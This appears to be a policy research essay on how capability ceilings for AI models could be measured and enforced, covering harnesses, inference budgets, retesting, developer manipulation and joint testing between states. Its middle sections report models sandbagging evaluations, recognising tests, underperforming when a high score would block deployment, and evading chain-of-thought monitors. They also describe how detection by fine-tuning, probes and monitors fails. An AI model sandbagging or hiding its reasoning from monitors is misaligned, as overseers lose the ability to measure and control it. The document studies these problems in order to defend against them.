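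The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations into summaries, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives each score, the cost of the run to the nearest thousand dollars, and the difference between the two harnesses in percentage points:

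| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) | 35.9 |

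The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Spending more didn't help. The most expensive run in the table scored 35.2%, so an agreement couldn't specify the test conditions just by setting a budget.

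OpenAI had explained the effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded its GPT-5.6 Sol model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

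Suppose an agreement had set a ceiling of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness. Astra would be 17 points below the ceiling on one test and 20 points above it on the other, and both results would be correct. Its developer would cite the first result, and a rival government would cite the second. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes the general point that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation conditions.

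Even careful readers can mistakenly compare scores from different test conditions. The comparison that spread after Astra's release was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 92 points. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra's gain was 55 points. TNW admits it made this mistake in its coverage. A test authority could make it too if it took the old model's score from a published table and tested the new model with better software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from both harnesses, each labeled.

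### More time and more attempts

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, because its games depend so heavily on memory. In a broader study from AISI, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They kept one simple harness and varied the number of attempts and the running time, which they measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt.

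The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The first column compares the largest budget that testers commonly use with the study's limit. The second shows the gain from letting a model submit further answers after its first. The third shows the gain from dividing a fixed budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one.

| Benchmark | Larger budget | Further submissions | Ten attempts instead of one |
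|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (programming) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures also come from only twelve problems, and the gain from a larger budget varied greatly between models. Still, a 12-point rise near the middle of a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 equals about 3.2 index points, slightly more than the whole step in the earlier example.

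The gains in programming are small partly because testers already allow a lot of running time there. The Decoder reports that success rates on these programming tests rose by about 25 percent when AISI started from a lower budget of one million tokens and raised it to ten million.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on what people could do with the answers. McFadyen and colleagues count a question as solved if any of the submitted answers is right. That makes sense for hacking, because an attacker soon finds out whether an attack has worked and can try again. It makes less sense for medical advice, where a patient with ten different answers may not know which to follow. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

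Telling a model whether its answer was right also raised scores on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A rule that allowed "repeated attempts" would therefore have to specify what feedback the model gets between them.

If the old and new models both score the same number of index points below what they can do, the measured step between them is still correct. But newer models usually gain more from large test budgets, because they can solve harder problems when they have time. Suppose the old model scores 40% on a small budget and 45% on a large one, while the new model scores 48% and 65%. With a slope of 0.15, the new model is 2.2 index points better on the small budget and 5.5 points better on the large one. A rule that limits each step to three points would therefore allow the new model if both models were tested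 on the small budget, but not if they were tested on the large one.

A small token budget can make hacking tests understate what a model can do. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models in AISI's data were still improving appreciably at 50 million tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 stages, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could finish it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Models run out of budget first on long tasks, so a low cap hides their ability to do the sort of work a serious attacker would want done. AISI and the company Irregular had already concluded in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

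### A repeatable score or the best possible one

An agreement could use a score measured under standard conditions. Inspectors in two countries could run the same questions with the same harness and budget, and should get nearly the same result. They could also estimate the model's best performance, which reflects the risk more closely because a determined attacker won't stop at the standard budget. But nobody can prove they have found it. A tester who spends another month may find a better harness, and a government that wants to delay a rival's model can always ask for the extra month.

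AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on one series of hacking tests so that results stay comparable over time. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI acknowledges that the cap limits the models' success, but says that without it they would succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps the series useful for tracking progress, but it makes each figure less useful as an estimate of danger.

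Negotiators could use a standard score to measure each step and a more thorough investigation to check the separate limits on hacking or biological weapons. They would then need a rule for when the two disagree. Near a dangerous level, the sensible rule is to use the higher figure, even though it is harder to reproduce.

**A fixed protocol** would list the prompts, tools, attempts and working time for every test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has a checklist that could be a starting point. Under it, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and record both the methods that worked and those that didn't. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models. Even if two teams follow the same protocol, it may therefore work better for some models than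 for others.

It should also specify how much effort testers put into each model. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon work and did less for the others. That is reasonable when staff are short, but a test authority that did the same could mistake its own extra work for a gain in capability. The authority might instead allow three engineer-weeks for every model, test each with both a common harness and the developer's own, and use the higher score. Under that rule, Astra's score would be 99.9%.

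If testers fine-tune a model on many similar problems and it still fails new ones, they have much better evidence that it lacks the ability. METR's template for dangerous capabilities requires this kind of effort before a company rules out an ability. The company must show that the model fails even when testers try as hard as a malicious person with the model's parameters and code might.

Inspectors need deep access to a model to fine-tune it, and fine-tuning for a dangerous task creates a more dangerous copy that they have to guard. The agreement must also permit the training. Fine-tuning with 1% of the compute of a 1e27 FLOP run would use 1e25 FLOP, a hundred times the post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The resulting score may be too high if training teaches a new skill instead of revealing an old one, or too low if it misses abilities that a model acquires only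 from material it reads while working. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* raises the second problem and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

**A stated running-time budget** is the easiest condition to write down, but the number chosen determines how much of a model's ability the test misses. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a wide range of budgets. An agreement could set ceilings at, say, 2 million and 50 million tokens, and require a longer test if the score were still rising at the end. Testing 71 tasks five times each, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million, that is about $89,000, which is small beside the cost of a frontier training run. Time is a tighter constraint than money, especially for tests at checkpoints, when a developer may have only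 a few weeks of training left.

The parties could widen the guard band to allow for whatever the tests missed, but they have little evidence of how much to add. METR's work on GPT-4 would suggest 2.4 index points, while the elaborate software in Pimpale and colleagues' comparison raised scores by about eight. With the 2.5 points already needed for measurement error, the guard band would be about 5 to more than 10 points wide, while each step in the agreement is only three points.

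A smaller band is enough if the agreement limits the rise in score from one model to the next and both are tested in the same way. If testing understates both by six points, the measured rise is still correct, so the band only has to cover differences in how far testing understates each model. Those differences can be large, because users may have had a year to build tools for the old model when the new one is only a few weeks old.

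Developers can also build the safety margin into the scoring. Davidson and colleagues describe a policy that Anthropic published in 2023, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached a danger threshold if it passed half the tasks. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A low pass mark therefore allows for persistent users and some later improvement, but it doesn't help with tasks the model can't yet do at all.

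### Gains after approval

Suppose a model passes a gate with a score of 158, below the ceiling of 161. Eight months later, somebody publishes a harness that raises the same model's score by five points to 163, which is above the ceiling.

Outsiders could quickly find ways to raise a model's score. Claude Opus 5 officially scores 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own software. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's tests of Astra. It still shows that outsiders have the means and a commercial reason to look for such gains.

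AI models can also help with this work. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which stronger models wrote harnesses for weaker ones, mostly for problems about what other people know, believe or want. The gains were large and reliable, and the stronger models typically needed only about five trial evaluations. The quality of the model writing the harness mattered more than the number of trials. If the same holds for other kinds of work, approving a new model at one step would also raise the capability of the older models that people already have.

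An agreement must therefore specify whether approval is permanent. Permanent approval is simple and lets companies plan, but it holds a model to the ceiling only on the day of the test. Regular retesting keeps the score current. METR's template requires new tests at least every six months, to catch improvements made after training, and whenever a developer has used four times the effective compute of the last model it tested fully. At the slope given earlier, four times the compute corresponds to about 6.4 index points. That is more than two three-point steps, so an agreement with steps of that size would need to require retesting after a smaller increase in compute.

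Retesting achieves little unless the parties have decided what to do about a model that now scores 163. They could withdraw it, which would follow the rule most closely but cause the most disruption for its users. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it could instead limit the model's tools or running time until the score under those limits was back below 161. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how customers use a model and block risky improvements, which could help to enforce such limits. The parties might also leave the model in use and keep the next ceiling at 164, so that developers gain one more point instead of three. In the meantime, a model above the highest level anyone had reviewed would remain in use.

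None of these remedies works once the developer has published the model's parameters, because anyone with a copy can add tools or extend the running time, and nobody can recall the copies. It would be reasonable to require a much wider guard band before publication, perhaps the full eight points from Pimpale and colleagues' example, and a narrower one for models that remain on the developer's computers.

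Existing models can also improve during the halt. If better harnesses raise the best model's score from 158 to 163, a fixed ceiling of 161 will already be below that score when training resumes. The parties could retest the model and set the ceiling three points above its new score, at 166, but capability would then rise eight points from its level at the start of the halt, five of them without review. They could include existing models in the retesting schedule from the first day, to at least learn of these gains before setting the first step.

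### What compute units count

GPT-6 Astra's training compute is the same whichever harness it uses. That makes a compute limit easier to apply, but people can still do more with the model in some harnesses than in others. If an agreement measured steps in FLOP, capability gains after approval would never count as violations, and nobody would be required to look for such gains.

Compute units can account for some of what happens after pre-training, usually by adding post-training compute to pre-training compute. This addition is becoming more important. In their 2025 article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. But light fine-tuning still hardly changes the total, however much it improves the model. Effective compute could correct for this, but someone would have to test the model to find the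 size of the correction.

An agreement could add a separate limit on running time, but inspectors would find it hard to enforce. Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and performs two operations per parameter. An attempt of 100 million tokens would take about 4e19 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in a day and a half at its rated speed. Inspectors who watch for training runs of 1e27 FLOP would have no reason to notice it. They could require companies to cap the tokens a customer may use on one task in licensed data centres, but customers could divide a long task among several accounts.

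## How could scores be manipulated to pass a gate?

High benchmark scores attract customers and investors, so most benchmark safeguards exist to stop developers from inflating them. Test designers keep questions private so that nobody can train a model on the answers, and METR counts cheating attempts as failures. A capability ceiling gives developers a reason to lower their scores instead. If the ceiling is 161 and a model would score 164, its developer wants the result to come out at least three points lower, and these safeguards don't prevent that.

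OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) guards against misleadingly low scores on tests of biological knowledge by counting refusals as correct answers, since a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer. On 60 questions about practical laboratory work, Astra scored 63%, well below the expert figure of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. It scored 90% when refusals and deliberately incomplete answers were counted as correct. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, the difference is 11 index points. The higher figure is probably too high, but under a ceiling it is safer to overestimate capability than to underestimate it. Inspectors could also ask for a version of the model without the refusal training.

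Customers limit how far a developer can push a score down. If a model with an official score of 160 performs like one that scores 166, customers will notice, and the developer will want to advertise the stronger performance. This check disappears if the developer keeps the model for its own AI research.

### Raising the baseline

Inflating an existing model's score still helps a developer when the agreement sets the next ceiling relative to that score. Suppose the best model before the halt has a true score of 158 but is recorded as 160. A three-point step then puts the ceiling at 163 instead of 161. If the developer also gets its new model measured two points too low, a model with a true score of 165 will pass, and capability will have risen by seven points instead of three.

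A developer could do much of this without lying. It could spend the halt building an excellent harness for the old model, then build a mediocre one for the new model. It could also argue about scoring rules, for instance by asking inspectors to count cheating as success for the baseline and as failure at the gate.

Inspectors could prevent most of this by retesting the old model alongside the new one, with fresh questions and equal effort. They would need a sealed copy of the old model from the start of the halt, so that nobody could train it on the tests in the meantime.

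A rule that counts each step from the last model's measured score would partly correct for hidden points at later gates. If steps are three points and a model's true score is 163 but inspectors measure 161, the next ceiling will be 164 instead of 166. A developer that hides two points every time stays two points ahead, but it has to hide more at each gate to pull further away. This works only if the agreement uses the same result for the gate and for the next baseline. Otherwise the developer will ask for a test that gives a higher score as soon as its model has passed. The correction is weaker when several companies share a ceiling, because a company whose model isn't the best can hide points without lowering the next baseline.

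### Different reasons for a low score

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer may arrange it, or a model may do it unasked, for instance because training has made it avoid the consequences of a high score. A developer can also build a model that really is weak at the tested tasks but strong at others. This isn't sandbagging, because the model's score on those tasks is accurate, but the score is a poor guide to its other abilities.

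Developers can also make a model underperform by accident, so finding a hidden ability does not prove that anyone cheated. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) mentions developers who try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it, and developers who train a model to stop refusing openly but leave it giving worse answers without saying so.

Intent to manipulate is even harder to prove when a model is much stronger in some subjects than others, because models developed honestly are uneven too. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, have long been better at programming than their general scores predict, and a company may have good commercial reasons to favour one skill. The practical defence is to test more subjects and change some of them at each gate without notice. This requires a stock of secret questions, kept by someone both sides trust.

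Models can underperform when told to. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. On the usual slope, that drop is about six index points, or two of the three-point steps.

### Do models recognise tests?

To underperform only on tests, a model has to tell them from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this with 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than its predecessors.

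Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never do so unprompted. They also assume the models answered honestly. A model that deliberately did poorly on this test would seem less able to spot tests than it is.

Other researchers search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in September 2025 in an experimental part of o3's training, before any safety training, and OpenAI revisited the results in March 2026. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. This is only partly reassuring for a capability ceiling, because reasoning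 about how someone would grade or monitor the answer, a broader category, became more common on both kinds of test.

In one experiment that closely resembles a gate, the model took a question-and-answer test after learning that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the test increased over training only in the first version. The released o3 underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of capabilities training, and OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment were at least partly why. A capability ceiling would give every model that takes the test the same incentive to underperform. Inspectors could leave the rule out of the test materials, but a public treaty would probably be in the training data.

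Newer models more often mention that they may be in a test. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of recognition in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and Astra's rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment verdict on one frontier model for the same reason. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes recognition of tests as significant and "not always verbalized".

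These percentages aren't rates of sandbagging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

It is safer to assume that models will recognize a gate's tests as tests, and to use methods that work anyway. Testers can disguise an alignment test as ordinary office work, but a hard mathematics problem with a single numerical answer looks like an exam no matter who sets it.

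### Can testers detect sandbagging?

The AI Futures Project expects companies to try to game a capability limit, but thinks inspectors would probably catch them. It suggests that inspectors fine-tune the model on the kind of task where they suspect deliberate failure, and that AI auditors read the company's research and development records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

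Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the first check in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a blue team had to find those two. The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

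Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the tested task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in twenty sandbags, and that fine-tuning exposes all of these but also raises the scores of 30% of honest models enough to look suspicious. Out of 100 models, inspectors would suspect about 33, but only five of those would be sandbagging, so a developer should not lose its training licence on that evidence alone.

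A gate, however, can work without a finding on whether anyone sandbagged. Inspectors need the model's score at full performance, so they could make the score after fine-tuning the official one, for both the old model and the new one. If the new model's score then exceeds the ceiling, the model fails, whether or not anyone cheated. The AI Futures Project's claim looks considerably stronger if it means that fine-tuning would make sandbagging ineffective, rather than that it would reveal who had done it.

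Even this weaker claim has limited support. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other tasks did not work, so inspectors need correct examples of the task they are testing. In the contest, these came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the Llama model behind all the contestants. At the frontier there is no stronger model to supply examples, and paying people to write correct solutions to week-long projects would be slow and expensive. The contest also used questions with clear right answers, and its sandbagging was planted. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance may be harder to remove when a model arrives at it through its own reasoning. They could not estimate a detection rate because the contest had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round.

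Methods that examine the model's internals might help resolve what fine-tuning leaves uncertain. In the contest, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also falsely flagged honest ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) summarises later research showing that probes work differently on different models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

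Testers can also add small random changes to a model's parameters. This normally makes a model perform worse, but it can make a sandbagging model perform better. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) explains that the noise disrupts the underperformance more than the underlying ability. Taylor and colleagues tried this method after the contest, when they already knew the answers. It looked promising, but they did not find strong evidence that it would have won the contest for the blue team.

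Reading the chain of thought is the easiest check, but it is becoming less reliable. Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reasoned that a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true, and OpenAI's later results support his doubt. When OpenAI told models to sandbag on the dangerous-knowledge test and avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. A monitor from OpenAI's production system, which saw the whole record, did no better on the knowledge test and caught 2.1% on the programming tasks.

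OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. When it told Astra only that a monitor was reading the chain of thought, Astra didn't hide its sandbagging. The tests therefore show what Astra can do when instructed, which is the relevant case if the developer is cheating. AISI found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can do this could presumably also give a wrong answer on purpose without revealing it in written reasoning.

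Much less evidence supports the AI Futures Project's second check, the audit of records. It makes sense for sandbagging that a developer arranges, since someone has to prepare the data, start the training and check that it worked. Auditors would also see from the records how a developer chose the training data for an uneven model. They would learn little about a model that underperforms of its own accord, because there may be no instruction to find. Reasoning about graders grew in o3 during ordinary capabilities training, though no one was aiming for it.

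An audit also covers only the records that exist. A company could do the incriminating training on chips that inspectors don't know about, then bring the finished model back. Inspectors who rely on records therefore also have to account for the company's chips, as they would under a compute limit.

### Comparison with evading a compute limit

People can evade compute limits too. They can train on undeclared chips, declare one large run as several small ones, or use distillation to train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Splitting runs and distillation don't help anyone evade a capability ceiling, because the finished model gets the same score however its developer made it. Undeclared chips can be used to evade both kinds of limit, because a model trained in secret is never tested at a gate.

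| Type of cheating | Evades a compute limit | Evades a capability ceiling | Where inspectors could find evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Yes | Yes | Chip sales, buildings, electricity use |
| One run declared as several | Yes | No | Chip use, then training logs |
| Learning from a stronger model | Yes | No | Training data, the stronger model's usage logs |
| Sandbagging arranged by the developer | No | Yes | Training records, staff, the model's parameters |
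| Sandbagging by the model itself | No | Yes | The model's parameters and chain of thought |
| Model weak only on tested tasks | No | Yes | Wider tests, choice of training data |
| Inflated baseline | No | Yes | A new test of the old model |

Hidden chips leave the best physical evidence. The 100,000 A100s in the earlier example would draw about 40 megawatts at 400 watts each, before cooling, and other people would have to sell the chips, build the data centers and supply the power. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls secret frontier training "vanishingly unlikely", even if developers spread a run across many sites. It argues that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it when it had a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive for a company under domestic law but less so for a treaty,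 because a government might run the secret project itself and would have no regulator to fear.

Physical inspection is less useful when a developer splits one training run into two and declares them separately. Inspectors can see that chips are busy, but they need logs to show that both runs produced the same model. An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting each developer's total training compute over a year.

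Learning from a stronger model leaves hardly any physical trace, because it looks like ordinary use of that model. The AI Futures Project believes this kind of learning already matters a great deal. It puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. The AI Futures Project also warns, in its proposal to reserve most of a company's compute for customers, that a company could have an outside firm generate training data and send it back. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and have auditors inside each company check compliance.

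Sandbagging differs from all of these because a developer can do it on declared chips, in an inspected building, with a legal amount of electricity. To detect it, inspectors need access to the model's parameters and the company's records. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one the company is running. The AI Futures Project mentions software that can prove claims like this, and thinks companies would find the proof hard to fake without tampering with their own machines. Governments have more ways to tamper, so the project wants checks built into the hardware for an international agreement.

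People inside the company may be the best source of evidence. The AI Futures Project recommends harsh penalties, staff interviews, whistleblower protection, and auditors with the same access as employees, as METR has had at Anthropic. But insiders may be less likely to expose sandbagging than a secret data centre, which involves builders, suppliers and hundreds of technicians, any of whom might talk. Sandbagging arranged by staff might involve only a handful of people with access to the training code, and if a model sandbags on its own, perhaps nobody knows.

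## Could rival states agree on a score?

Two states that see the same logs should arrive at the same FLOP count for a training run. A capability score depends on the testers' choices, so two honest teams can get different results from the same model. Under a ceiling on scores, each state also gains if its own developers' models score low and its rival's score high, and each knows this about the other.

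Before the first gate they would have to settle at least the following:

| What to settle | Why the states might disagree | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each prefers tasks on which its own models look weak | Fix the subjects and the range of difficulty for the whole step |
| Secret questions | Whoever holds them could pass them to its own developers | Each state writes half |
| Access to the model | Parameters are valuable and easy to copy | Test on secured hardware that both sides have inspected |
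| Harness | Software built for one model can raise its score a great deal | Use a common harness and the developer's own, and take the higher score |
| Scoring rule | Graders differ about partial answers, refusals and cheating | Mark automatically where possible, with written rules for the rest |
| Disputed results | Each state trusts its own testers more | Agree in advance which result counts until a retest |

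A single government would face most of these choices too. Secret questions, access and disputes become much harder when the two sides are rivals.

### Who writes the secret questions?

A government that tests its own companies can keep the questions secret from them. If rival states share a test, each could give the questions it writes to its own developers, who could train a model to answer them wrong. Each could also write questions that suit the other side's new model, to push that model's score over the ceiling.

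A technique from cryptography called cut-and-choose would help keep unfair questions out of the test. Each state writes 400 questions and gives the other a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The other state picks 200 questions at random to open and inspect. If those look fair, the 200 unopened questions become the first state's half of the test. A state that included 20 unfair questions would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all past inspection. With only five, it would have about a 3% chance, but five questions can't change the score much. The method assumes that inspectors can recognise an unfair question, which may be difficult if the unfairness depends on a rival's unpublished training data.

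Inspection doesn't stop a state from leaking its own questions. The simplest fix is to score each model only on questions that the rival wrote. The rival would be tempted to write easy ones, but the index adjusts for difficulty. Both sides could measure that difficulty by giving the questions to older models from each country.

Two hundred questions of about the right difficulty, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, would measure a model with a standard error of roughly 0.9 index points, which is precise enough to be useful. But the states would have to assume that a rival had seen any question already used, so every gate would need a new set. Writing new sets is practical for short mathematics problems but hardly so for tasks that take an expert a week. METR's whole collection, which included tasks of every length, came to only 228.

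Cut-and-choose also fails for the most dangerous subjects. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would open 200 questions about biological weapons for the other's inspectors. For limits in those subjects, the states might have to use questions about ordinary laboratory work instead, or let each government test its own companies and report only the result.

### Allies testing the same model

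Some governments have already tested a model together under friendly conditions, through a network of AI safety institutes that was founded in November 2024. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network took a new name and a narrower mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not on AISI's list of members, which consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

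For the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, in October and November 2024. These were their results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) |
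|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that they were extracting the final answer in different ways and cutting off the model's reasoning at different lengths. Fixing this raised Singapore's result by 6.3 percentage points, which on the usual slope is about 7 index points, or more than two of the three-point steps. The error looks this large in index points because both scores are close to the maximum, but a gate that relied on a nearly saturated benchmark would have the same problem. Even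 after the correction, the British and American results were 2.6 index points apart.

On the reading test, the Americans had the model reason before answering and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the British gave it basic instructions and no examples. Neither side made a mistake, but the American score was 9.4 points higher, or about 3.7 index points if the score is treated like an ordinary pass rate. If a score of 73 had been legal and 83 illegal, both governments could have defended their figures in good faith.

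The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The United States is not listed as a participant in either.

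Half of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. People and two other models judged whether each model had behaved safely. The human and model judges disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the judge. In one task, a model had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the model judges classified this request as harmless. The human judges also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether it is acceptable to send a doctor personal data without removing the name.

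Translation added more errors. The teams translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Sometimes they changed a name in the task but not in the tool meant to look it up, so the tool failed. A Chinese version of an American test could therefore be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to the model. The model judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

These tests measured safe behaviour, which is more often a matter of opinion than capability is. A hacking puzzle that ends with a hidden password is easy to mark in any language, but long, open-ended research tasks are harder to mark and become more important as models improve. If two states' graders disagree on 15% of such tasks, and one state always passes the model on those tasks, a score of 50% becomes 65%, a difference of about four index points.

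The other half of the exercise is more encouraging. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Of the other factors, only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made a clear difference, and only for one model. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped. Five attempts per task gave nearly as stable a result as ten.

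If most settings hardly matter, negotiators can simply pick reasonable values. But both models were weak, especially on the harder puzzles, and extra budget doesn't help a model that is stuck. AISI later found that stronger models were still improving at 50 million tokens. States would have to recheck which settings matter with each new generation of models.

The network has published guidance based on its experience. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes steps for running, tracking and debugging an evaluation. Two rivals could adopt much of this. They would find it harder to show each other everything, which is what solved the problem in 2024, because transcripts from a frontier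 model are valuable to a competitor, who can train on them.

### One rival grading the other

The United States has already graded Chinese models on its own. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American institute that took part in the first joint test, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI didn't need permission because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so CAISI could run them on its own servers.

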